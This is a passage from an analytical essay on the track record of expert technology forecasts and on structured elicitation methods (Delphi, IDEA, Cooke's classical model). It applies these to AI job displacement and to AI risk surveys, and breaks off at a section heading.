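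The review's summaries are often easier to satisfy than the statements people voted on. It summarizes the 2011 result as "Tech firms would protect users from government interference," but respondents had chosen a scenario in which a Western telecommunications company would face significant penalties in other markets if it blocked or monitored protesters for an authoritarian government. The statement about work said that knowledge workers had "willingly eliminated" the boundary between work and personal time and were better off for it. Vogels and colleagues judged it true because COVID-19 had sent many Americans home to work, but that doesn't show that workers gave up the boundary willingly or benefited from losing it.

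The organisers also interviewed nine of the original respondents, and introduced most of them as people who had seen what was coming. They described Louis Nauges, an internet strategist, as having anticipated the rise of mobile connectivity well. In 2005–06 he wrote that the mobile internet would be dominant, but also that by 2020 most mobile networks would offer at least one gigabit per second "anywhere, anytime" and devices would hold no applications of their own. Typical speeds in 2020 were a small fraction of that, and phones stored many apps. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher, had expected society to be well into replacing its industrial-age institutions by 2020. He told the interviewers that this would take about another ten years.

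The interviews are still useful because some of the nine interviewees were frank about how they made their forecasts. 'Gbenga Sesan, who runs a digital rights organisation in Nigeria, said he had been "speaking from a place of hope" when he made his prediction about work. If other respondents did the same, some of the 56% who agreed with him were describing what they hoped would happen.

### Scoring the eight topics again

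In the table below, a statement that the majority accepted counts as right if every important part came true, and as wrong if an important part clearly failed. The scores are reversed for statements the majority rejected. A topic counts as not resolvable if the verdict depends on something nobody measured.

| Topic and date of canvassing | Majority view of 2020 | Conclusion in the review | New score | What another judge might say |
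|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, 2009–10 | 81%: the internet has made people smarter, and they make better choices | Complex; no verdict | **Not resolvable.** Nobody agreed on a measure, or knows how people would have fared without the internet | Right, because people can look up almost anything; or wrong, because so much of what they find is unreliable |
| Tolerance, 2007–08 | 56% rejected: people are much more tolerant, largely thanks to the internet, with less violence and bigotry | Worries about polarisation and online hate groups | **Right.** There was no broad fall in strife and bigotry that anyone could credit to the internet | Not resolvable, because acceptance of gay marriage grew alongside extremism |
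| Technology firms, 2011 | 51%: Western firms face significant penalties if they help authoritarian governments against protesters | Neither this scenario nor its opposite happened | **Wrong.** Some firms helped governments to censor dissent, and no general system of penalties existed | Partly right, because the statement also said only that firms would be "expected" to follow norms |
| English, 2005–06 | 57% rejected: the internet has levelled the world into one space, and English displaces some languages | Somewhat accurate, with large caveats | **Right.** Nearly half of humanity was still offline, and many languages had active communities online | Not resolvable, because 61% of websites used English and nobody measured displacement |
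| Virtual and augmented reality, 2005–06 and 2007–08 | 56%: most people in advanced communities can be more productive in virtual reality; 55%: most well-equipped users spend part of the day in virtual or augmented worlds | Neither had happened | **Wrong.** Most people used neither technology regularly | The second was right, if phone filters and online games count |
| Work and personal time, 2007–08 | 56%: knowledge workers have willingly dropped the boundary, and people are better off | Indisputably true | **Not resolvable.** The boundary blurred, but nobody measured whether people were better off overall | Right, because it blurred; or wrong, because lockdowns did much of the blurring |
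| Mobile service, 2005–06 | 56%: networks work together perfectly, and anyone anywhere can get service at extremely low cost | Wide coverage, but uneven use and prices | **Wrong.** About 7% of people had no 3G coverage, and a gigabyte cost $75 on average in Zimbabwe | Right in spirit, because 93% did have coverage |
| Institutions, 2009–10 | 72%: online cooperation has made them significantly more efficient and responsive | Mixed evidence; no verdict | **Not resolvable.** The statement set no measure of efficiency or responsiveness | Right, because government responsiveness rose in most countries; or wrong, because most Americans doubted their own officials' |

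On this scoring, the majority was right on two of the eight topics and wrong on three, and the other three can't be settled. A generous judge could reasonably count six as correct by accepting the general direction of the forecasts about intelligence, work, mobile service and institutions. Rainie's praise would then make more sense. The best argument for fixing a scoring rule before anyone knows the outcome is that judges can reach either total from largely the same facts.

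In both successes, the majority rejected a long statement with several parts, and such statements usually turn out wrong in at least one part. Someone who had thought every scenario too ambitious would have been right on all five topics that can be settled, while the majority was right on two. This comparison favours the sceptic, because a strict rule makes long statements hard to satisfy. But the respondents could see how long the statements were, and most of them still accepted six of the eight.

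Five topics are also far too few to establish an accuracy rate. With two correct majorities out of five, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of correct majorities would run from about 5% to 85%, even if the topics were a random sample of everything the series has predicted. The results also can't show whether large majorities are more reliable than small ones, because the majorities of 81% and 72% were on topics that nobody can settle, and all the others were between 51% and 57%. The earlier figures therefore don't help a reader judge how much to trust the 82% in the 2026 report.

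The organisers could improve on this with little effort by giving all 33 scenarios to outside judges who do not know how respondents voted, asking each judge to score them by a published rule, and reporting how often the judges agreed. Many of the scenarios would turn out to be unresolvable, which would also be useful to know.

### What respondents missed

Jamais Cascio, a futurist at the Institute for the Future, argued in 2009 that the internet was making people better at solving new problems. When the organisers interviewed him in October 2020, he said he had "entirely missed" its impact on emotion. He and others had thought of the internet as a way to find information, but people mainly used it to interact with one another. Social media platforms demanded attention and provoked strong reactions, and Cascio thought this did far more harm to people's thinking than search engines.

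The questionnaire had the same gap. The scenario on intelligence covered whether Google was making people stupid, a question taken from the title of a 2008 article by the writer Nicholas Carr, but not whether the internet would make them angry. More respondents would not have fixed this, because the percentages could only describe the effects the organisers had thought to ask about.

Cascio also regretted assuming that it was good for marginalised groups to find each other online. He said some groups were marginalised because they were harmful. Christine Boese, a digital strategist, foresaw part of this in 2007–08, when she wrote that extremists would find more support for their views online than face to face, and that the middle ground would shrink. But she expected the polarisation to remain mostly online. She did not foresee algorithmic feeds tailored to each user, or how far people who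 met in person would come to live in separate realities.

Respondents therefore anticipated some of the social effects, but this shows in individual essays, not in the percentages. The 56% who doubted that tolerance would grow could have had many different reasons, and only an essay like Boese's described a mechanism. Such an essay is easier to pick out in 2020 than it was in 2008, when readers couldn't yet know that many of the others would prove less perceptive. For someone deciding between two kinds of alignment work, this is another reason to collect mechanisms from the 2026 essays and to be wary of drawing conclusions from what the essayists left out.

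### The 2014 question about jobs

The canvassing most relevant to AI ran from November 2013 to January 2014. The organisers invited more than 12,000 experts and interested members of the public and also advertised on several mailing lists. According to Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), 1,896 people answered a question about whether AI and robotic devices would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Of these, 48% said yes and 52% said no.

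It is hard to say who was right, because no one counts the jobs that AI has created and destroyed. The United States had roughly 20 million more jobs in 2025 than at the start of 2014, but population growth and the recovery from the financial crisis could explain the increase even if machines destroyed more jobs than they created.

The literal question is unresolved, but the best recent evidence leans somewhat towards "no". Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That is a worrying gap for one age group, but the far worse outcomes that many of the 48% described did not happen. Pew Research Center summarised their concerns as including masses of people who are effectively unemployable and breakdowns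 in the social order. One respondent, an adviser to a government ministry, wrote that the first major social unrest from automation would have come by 2025.

The yes-or-no format also put people who largely agreed on opposite sides. Jeremy Epstein, a computer scientist, was on the "yes" side, although he thought the net number of jobs lost would be "fairly small". William Schrader, who co-founded an early internet provider, was on the "no" side, although he could not see why anyone would need taxi or lorry drivers once self-driving vehicles worked reliably. He thought society would not accept them until after 2025. Both men expected driving jobs to disappear eventually and few jobs overall to have gone by 2025. John Markoff, a technology reporter at the New York Times, believed the matter was too hard to predict and complained that the form did not allow that answer.

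### Driverless cars, assistants and office work

The organisers also asked how far AI and robots would be part of ordinary life by 2025. The replies contain more specific predictions, which are easier to check than the vote on jobs.

Vint Cerf of Google thought driverless cars were "very likely by 2025". He was right if he meant that they would exist. By late 2025 Waymo, which has the same owner as Google, was selling driverless rides in parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and Chinese companies ran similar services. But Waymo's fleet was a few thousand cars in a country with more than 280 million vehicles. Doc Searls, a researcher at Harvard, made the most accurate prediction. In Pew Research Center's *Predictions for the State of AI and Robotics in 2025*, he wrote that 2025 was probably too early to see many self-driving cars "except perhaps in a few isolated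 geographies". He sensibly reasoned that a century of driving customs and regulations would take a long time to adapt.

The essayists who predicted sweeping effects did worse. Stowe Boyd, a technology analyst, wrote that driverless vehicles would immediately replace taxi and truck drivers, and that perhaps 70% of cars in cities would go away. He also expected that by 2025 robots would deliver pizzas and doctors would look at X-rays only when several AI systems disagreed. None of this had happened by then. Boyd is also one of the nine people interviewed for the 2020 review, which presents him as having correctly predicted that the internet would break up along national lines, so anyone who read only the review would get a very favourable impression of his forecasting.

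Predictions about digital assistants did better. Cerf expected Google search to become a conversation, and by 2025 Google offered a conversational version. Judith Donath, a fellow at Harvard, wrote that people chatting online would often find it difficult to tell a person from a program. Language models had made this true by 2025. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, was right that people would rely heavily on assistants but wrong that they would mostly speak to them, as typing remained common. An unnamed chief executive predicted an assistant that would answer the phone, keep the diary, do the shopping and manage its owner's finances. Some products could do parts of this in 2025, but few people had handed over all of these tasks.

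Many respondents wrongly assumed that machines would take over driving and cleaning while people kept the jobs that needed creativity or thought. Ordinary users could get an essay or a working program from a language model before most of them had seen a driverless taxi. One anonymous software engineer did better, predicting that AI would take people by surprise by 2025 because it had been oversold for so long that they had forgotten about it. Fred Hapgood, a science writer, correctly predicted that a human would still wait on customers in even a medium-quality restaurant.

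The outcome for routine office work is still changing quickly. Per Ola Kristensson, a lecturer in human-computer interaction, expected AI tools to be replacing routine legal work, accounting and administration by 2025. Gallup (November 2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year. But only 16% used it every day, which suggests that most office workers were getting occasional help from AI rather than being replaced by it.

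The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, and the best agent produced work at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5% of them. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 41.3% on the same test for its latest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A sceptic who said in 2014 that AI could not do most office work by 2025 was right, but that success is a poor guide to what AI will be able to do by 2030.

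### Why an even split says so little

Like the 82% in the 2026 report, the 48% who answered "yes" are a share of people, not a probability. A tiny selection effect would also be enough to reverse the majority, because "no" was only 2 points above half. If the invitation list had 12,000 people, Meng's formula gives a typical error of about 6 points for a correlation of 0.05 between people's opinions and whether they answered.

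A vote is evidence about the future only if people would have voted differently had the future been different. Suppose respondents had some insight, and 55% of the full list would say "yes" if AI were going to destroy more jobs than it created, but 45% would if it were not. The published 48% is 7 points from the first figure and 3 from the second. If errors from selection and wording are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, that result is only about 1.2 times as probable if "no" is right as if "yes" is right. Someone who gave "no" a 50% chance before seeing the result should then give it about 55%.

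The split did give readers a good reason to distrust anyone who was certain about the answer, especially since both sides appealed to the same history of automation. A company planning its workforce in 2014 would have done well to prepare for both outcomes, but it could have reached that conclusion without the vote count, by reading one good essay from each side.

An even split also guarantees that some of the essays will look prescient, because roughly 900 people or more would have been right whichever way the question turned out. Pew Research Center quoted both sides at length, so a journalist looking back from 2026 can easily find a remarkable prediction or an embarrassing one. A few impressive quotations are therefore no evidence that a canvassing's predictions are accurate overall. To find out, someone would have to score all the checkable predictions, or a random sample of them, including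 the many forgotten ones.

### How unaided experts do elsewhere

Better evidence about expert judgment comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored all the forecasts he collected. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he gathered forecasts over almost twenty years from people whose work involved political or economic prediction. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that Tetlock typically gave them three possible outcomes and asked how likely each was on a scale from 0 to 10. For economic growth, the options might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%. With ranges like these, Tetlock could compare the forecasts with later events without having to decide what a word like "significantly" meant.

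*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports the accuracy of some 28,000 predictions by about 280 experts. The average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than any of the experts. Political views, qualifications and access to secret information made little difference, but style of thinking mattered. Experts who drew on many sources and readily changed their minds, whom Tetlock called foxes, beat random guessing by a modest margin. Those who applied one big idea to everything, whom he called hedgehogs, did worse than chance.

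This does not show that expertise is worthless, though it is sometimes read that way. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, Collins points out that although the experts were bad, other people were worse. Tetlock also needed questions uncertain enough to test the experts, so he left out much of what experts reliably know. And the figures describe the average expert, who is usually less accurate than the average of many experts' forecasts, because individual errors partly cancel out. Later tournaments have made use of this effect.

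A canvassing gets less of this benefit because errors that most respondents share, such as enthusiasm for virtual reality, do not cancel out however many people answer. Its format may also favor hedgehogs, since a short opinion piece with one bold thesis reads better than a list of qualifications. In 2014 Rob Atkinson, who led a technology think tank, wrote that automation had never led to fewer jobs "and never will in the future". His side now looks closer to right, so a confident forecast can still be correct, but Tetlock found over thousands of forecasts that those made in a confident style tended to be less accurate.

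Tetlock's experts mostly answered questions about politics and economics, so reviews of old technology forecasts are a closer comparison. The most careful is Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Mullins took 761 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, most of them from the 1960s to the 1990s, and could check 435. A forecast counted as a success if it was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

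By that standard, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time and economic forecasts 18%. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those that came from asking experts 16%. Nearly all 61 of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation study, which used an early form of Delphi, so the 16% is limited evidence about asking experts in general. Perhaps those particular experts were poor forecasters, or their questions were harder. Some of their forecasts were also hard to interpret because they seemed to predict things that already existed, such as a light rocket weapon for soldiers. Mullins still found that every method did better than an uninformed guess.

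Applying this rule to the 2014 canvassing would change some of the verdicts. An eleven-year forecast gets a margin of about three years on either side, so Kristensson's prediction about office work could still prove correct as late as 2028. The predictions about virtual reality would still fail, because their margin of about four years has passed.

A list more like the canvassings' scenarios came from the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who in 1967 published 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported that a panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communication. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, puts the overall figure at about 45%. He argues that Kahn and Wiener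 had apparently expected 90–95% to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. The eight judges also differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had happened. They disagreed particularly over vaguely worded items, such as "New techniques for keeping physically fit."

These collections have their own selection problems. Mullins could not check 326 of the usable forecasts, which may have been more or less accurate than the rest. After a wider search, Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that old long-range forecasts were difficult to learn much from, partly because so many were too imprecise to judge. The 35% and 45% figures also depend on how bold the forecasts were, and a list of safe predictions would score far higher, so neither figure gives the chance that a claim in the 2026 report is true.

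An older review, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), is more relevant to the choice between sudden and gradual dangers. It compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Specific expertise made no difference to accuracy, and general technical expertise helped only a little, if at all.

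The canvassings loosely fit that pattern. Respondents in 2005–06 were roughly right that mobile networks would spread across the world, and Cerf was right about conversational search, but the effects on intelligence, emotion and jobs were much harder to foresee or even to define. The 2026 report's forecast that AI will soon play a much larger role is mostly about the spread of a technology, while its claim that people will gradually lose their agency is about effects on society, which respondents have predicted less accurately.

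## What structured elicitation does differently

A formal procedure for questioning experts doesn't guarantee good forecasts. The weakest results in Mullins's review came from the 1964 RAND study, which was an early Delphi. But Mullins compared those forecasts with events, and choosing between methods requires comparing experts who follow a procedure with similar people who don't. In most such comparisons, the experts who follow a procedure do better.

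### Delphi

According to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*, Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Ted Gordon developed Delphi at RAND in the 1950s for subjects on which nobody had numerical data. In the earlier example, specialists estimate what share of welfare decisions will get no human review in 2035. Under Delphi, each would send the organiser a number and a reason, and the other members would never learn who wrote what. Most of the influential essays in a canvassing are signed, so a futurist known for bold predictions has a reason to keep making them. An anonymous panellist can give a dull answer, or change it later, without risking their reputation.

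The organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* lists the usual contents: the median, a measure of the spread, the panellist's previous answer and some or all of the written comments. Some organisers pass on only the comments of people whose ratings were unusually high or low. A panellist who said 70% then has to consider why someone else said 5%, whereas contributors to a canvassing don't see one another's arguments before publication.

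Next, the members answer again. In a canvassing, people answer only once, so if they misread a question, the mistake stays in the results. In the welfare example, the high estimates might come from people who don't count an official's one-click approval, as in Alf Rehn's essay, as a review, and the low ones from people who count any signature. Once the organiser sees this in the comments, they can ask about each case separately. After two or three rounds, the organiser reports the median and spread of the final answers, so readers don't have to rely on an editor's impression of what a "vast majority" of essayists thought.

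In the standard review of whether Delphi works, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) counted studies that compared Delphi panels with "statistical groups", meaning averages of answers that people gave once, alone. Delphi did better in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. Against ordinary groups that discussed the question, it did better in five and worse in one, again with two ties. If Delphi made no difference, a result at least as good as 12 to 2 would happen by luck about once in 150 times, and one at least as good as 5 to 1 about once in nine. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that Delphi beats a simple average, but only thin evidence that it beats a meeting.

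A count of wins doesn't show how much accuracy improved. Rowe and Wright also warn that the laboratory versions often differed from the original Delphi concept, for instance in the panellists' expertise and the feedback they got. They think a Delphi run to ideal specifications might do even better. But they found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, which suggests that having some structure matters more than the particular rules.

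### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is a modified Delphi in which members talk to one another between two private rounds of estimates.

| Step | What happens | Fault in a canvassing that it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Each member studies the question alone, then gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them | A ticked box shows which side people are on but not how sure they are |
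| Discuss | Members see everyone's anonymous estimates, and a facilitator asks for the reasons behind them | Nobody challenges a weak argument or notices that people have read a question differently |
| Estimate | Each member privately gives a new set of numbers | People can't correct an answer after learning something |
| Aggregate | The organiser combines the final numbers with a formula | Editors decide what the answers add up to |

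Members choose their own confidence level because this reduces overconfidence, but it makes their ranges hard to compare. The organiser therefore stretches or shrinks each range to a common level, usually 80%. If *b* is the best guess, *l* the lowest plausible value and *m* the stated confidence in per cent, the new lower limit is

*b* − (*b* − *l*) × 80/*m*

and the upper limit follows in the same way. Someone whose best guess is 20%, with 60% confidence in a range from 10% to 40%, would get a new range from about 7% to 47%. The formula is crude, so members see the result and can change it in the next round.

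Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of days with warm water. Of the 305 people they invited, 76 completed the first round and 58 the second, working in eight randomly formed groups. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and discussion improved both. Accuracy did not clearly differ by professional background, so job titles would have been little help in choosing the best forecasters.

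Discussion can correct individual mistakes before they distort a group's estimate. For one question, participants estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, divers would count on average in each two-minute tow over a particular reef. One participant entered 60, apparently after confusing the starfish count with the percentage of coral cover, and lowered it to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. In a group of ten, an answer of 60 adds six to the average, so this one mistake would have made the group's estimate far too high. Two other questions turned out to be ambiguous even though the agencies that collected the data had checked the wording, and the facilitator clarified them before the second round.

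*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) measures the benefit more exactly. Five groups of five people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, judged how likely 25 published findings were to hold up when other scientists repeated the study. The replication results were already known, but the researchers had left out findings that had attracted media attention. After discussion, 254 of the 625 individual estimates became more accurate, 121 less accurate, and 250 stayed the same. Twenty of the 25 people improved overall.

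The improvement was modest, however. The average Brier score fell by 0.03, when individual scores before discussion ranged from 0.127 to 0.251. The study also had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without discussion, so some of the gain may have come from thinking twice. The groups' average answer was on the right side of 50% for 84% of the findings. In an earlier project, a simple survey got 86% of a different set of 21 findings right. Because the findings differed, the comparison doesn't show that surveys are as good, but it does show that people can do well on this kind of question without a protocol.

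### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA normally count every panellist equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to panellists who have shown that they can accurately judge how much they know. This addresses a basic weakness of canvassings, where readers have little besides contributors' job titles to go on when deciding whose numbers to trust.

The organiser first writes test questions from the experts' own field. The experts must not know the answers, but the organiser does or soon will. Every expert then gives three estimates for each test question and each question of real interest. The truth should have a 5% chance of being below the lowest estimate, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest.

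These estimates divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Over 20 test questions, a calibrated expert can therefore expect 1, 9, 9 and 1. If *N* is the number of questions, *p* the expected share in each range and *s* the share that actually fell there, the test statistic is

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where Σ means adding up the four ranges. Suppose an expert's counts are 6, 4, 4 and 6. Twelve of the 20 true values then lie outside ranges that should have missed only about two. The shares are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so the statistic is

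40 × [2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45)] ≈ 30

The organiser compares this with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. There are three because the four counts must add up to 20, so any three of them determine the fourth. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

| Expert | True values in the four ranges | Test statistic | Accuracy score |
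|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly as expected | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slightly overconfident | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| Overconfident | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| Very overconfident | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 30.0 | 0.0000014 |

The score falls extremely fast, and an expert can't avoid this by giving enormous ranges, because the method also scores how informative the answers are. If *r* is the share of all the values under consideration that each of the expert's four ranges covers, the information score is

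Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*)

Suppose the slightly overconfident expert's 5% and 95% estimates typically span the middle 60% of the possible values, while the very overconfident expert's span only the middle 20%. If both experts always put their 50% estimate in the centre, their information scores are 0.23 and 1.15 respectively.

An expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy score multiplied by their information score. That product is 0.14 for the slightly overconfident expert and 0.0000016 for the very overconfident one. The second expert's answers count about 90,000 times less, even though they are five times as informative. In practice, such an expert usually gets no weight, because the method also sets a minimum accuracy score, chosen so that the combined answers do best on the test questions.

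The example is less extreme than it looks. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 studies done between 2006 and 2015, in which the best expert's accuracy score was typically about 890,000 times the worst's. Fewer than a third of the experts in these studies were statistically accurate, according to Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*. If contributors to canvassings are similar, most would give ranges that are too narrow or otherwise badly placed if asked for them.

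### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when both were scored on the test questions used to set the performance weights. This is weak evidence, because a method that picks the people who did best on a test will naturally look good on the same test. Ideally someone would check the forecasts the studies were meant to produce, but organisers consult experts largely because the answers are unavailable, and most never become known.

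The usual substitute is to set the weights using some of the test questions and try them on the others. The statistician Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest and checked the prediction for the missing question. Performance weights did better in nine of the 14 studies he examined, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but it disappeared when they extended the analysis to 40 studies.

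Cooke objects that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is unfair to them. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast for tails drops to 32%. The analyst then tests this forecast on the removed toss, which was a tail. Removing a head lowers the forecast for heads in the same way, so performance weights look bad because each test removes the evidence that would have balanced them.

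Colson and Cooke instead set the weights with 80% of the test questions, tried them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every way of dividing the questions (45 ways for ten questions). Performance weights scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. Their typical advantage on the combined score shrank from a factor of 3.4 on the original questions to about 1.4 on new ones.

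The factor of 1.4 that Colson and Cooke found came entirely from narrower ranges. On new questions, performance weights had about 75% of the accuracy score of equal weights but twice the information score. Multiplying those ratios gives 1.5, which is close to 1.4. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which used the method on foodborne disease, reports the same trade-off. Someone who values precise estimates will prefer performance weights, but a decision-maker who mainly fears being confidently wrong about AI has a good reason to prefer equal weights.

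Cooke invented the method, helped run the test and decided the winner with his own scoring rule. A separate team led by Justin Eggstaff also used a different measure, the distance between the combined middle estimate and the truth. Performance weights came closer in 74% of the team's 75 million predictions for held-out questions. Those predictions all come from just 62 studies, so there is less evidence than 75 million suggests, but the result shows that the advantage doesn't come only from Cooke's scoring rule.

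Performance weights can still do worse than equal weights in a particular study. In one of the 33, about San Diego, they did so however many test questions the analysts used to set them. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method "fairly demanding". About half of the 33 studies used ten test questions, and an organiser with fewer than ten good ones would probably do better to weight everyone equally.

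The organiser's method of averaging can matter as much as the weights. Suppose one expert thinks AI will make between 0% and 10% of welfare decisions on its own by 2035, and another thinks between 90% and 100%. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 45% to 55%, which both experts consider wrong. Averaging the probabilities they give each outcome keeps both possibilities and shows the disagreement. Averaging the ends produced answers that failed a standard test of statistical accuracy in 18 of the 33 studies. The method is still common because it is easy, and the Great Barrier Reef study used it. Readers of an AI elicitation should check whether it averaged the ends, because experts on AI often disagree by as much as the two in this example.

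### Structured elicitation on AI

Researchers have applied IDEA most thoroughly to cybercrime. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), they showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task that an imaginary language model could solve on a hacking test. The experts then estimated the chance that a criminal group using such a model would successfully build and deploy malware. By repeating this with harder tasks, the researchers could translate a test score into a risk estimate.

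Structured elicitation takes a lot of the experts' time. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a model of a single kind of ransomware attack had ten risk factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 judgments, each with four numbers and a written reason. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how its organisers saved effort by focusing discussion on the estimates where experts disagreed most. Even so, a panel working at this level of detail can cover only one type of crime, while a canvassing can cover the whole of society in one evening of a contributor's time.

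In 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute on a much broader subject, what would happen if AI automated AI research. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). One question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The organisers defined this as "effective compute", which combines computing power and better algorithms, growing as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

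| Median forecast | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Progress becomes three times as fast | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outdoes human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The conditional question is the most useful part of the design because it shows what the two groups disagree about. Their forecasts of faster progress differed by 12 percentage points, but by only 2.5 once they assumed AI could do month-long research projects. Most of that disagreement was about what AI would be able to do, which tests can settle. The disagreement over extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, remained even when the groups assumed progress became ten times as fast. A canvassing can show that people disagree about AI's effects, but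 it can't separate these two disagreements.

The pilot also shows the problem with leaving out discussion. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were divided about what it implied. IDEA's discussion step is meant to find such misunderstandings, but METR does not describe one in its account of the pilot. METR treats the results as only suggestive. With eight experts, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth highest answers, and on several questions participants differed by factors of thousands or more, so replacing one person could change the result considerably. There is also little point in combining the two groups' forecasts into one number when they differ so much on extreme events.

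#### A Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the study most relevant to the alignment researcher's decision. It reports a three-round Delphi held between September and November 2025 with 272 experts, 214 of whom completed every round. The experts rated 24 risks, including the loss of human agency, AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, and AI with dangerous capabilities. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. The Elon canvassing did not compare gradual and sudden dangers in this way.

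Five risks had the highest average severity if governments and companies took no extra measures:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

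Neither loss of human agency nor AI with conflicting goals is among them, and neither made the top five when all 272 experts named the three risks that concerned them most. This counts somewhat against Anderson's message that the central danger is gradual, since weapons and dangerous capabilities are the risks on the list that could most easily cause a sudden disaster. But power can become concentrated slowly. The gap between first and fifth place is a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale, so the order within the top five means almost nothing.

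The design also favours sudden dangers. Five years is a short time for officials to lose their skills or for people to hand over most of their decisions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may more easily imagine security harms than gradual social changes reaching the upper levels of the scale. The study's definition of "catastrophic" covers over a million deaths, but also a financial loss of $100 billion or a worldwide loss of privacy, so a 21% chance of catastrophe is very different from a 21% chance of the disaster most readers will picture.

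The finding that 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe is also easy to misuse. If the risks were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. They almost certainly aren't independent, because a single attack could involve dangerous capabilities, weapons and competition between states. Saeri and colleagues warn that the experts never estimated the combined probability.

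#### Replacing the experts with language models

Some researchers have simulated expert panels because real ones are expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) examines panels of language models that estimate risks in Delphi-style rounds, and mentions an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but were too positive. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gave three reasons to want such a substitute: experts are scarce, few of them understand both AI development and the area at risk, and elicitation is expensive. Some also worried that nobody had properly tested the idea. Simulated panels could help test questions before real experts see them, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence.

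### What structure does not cure

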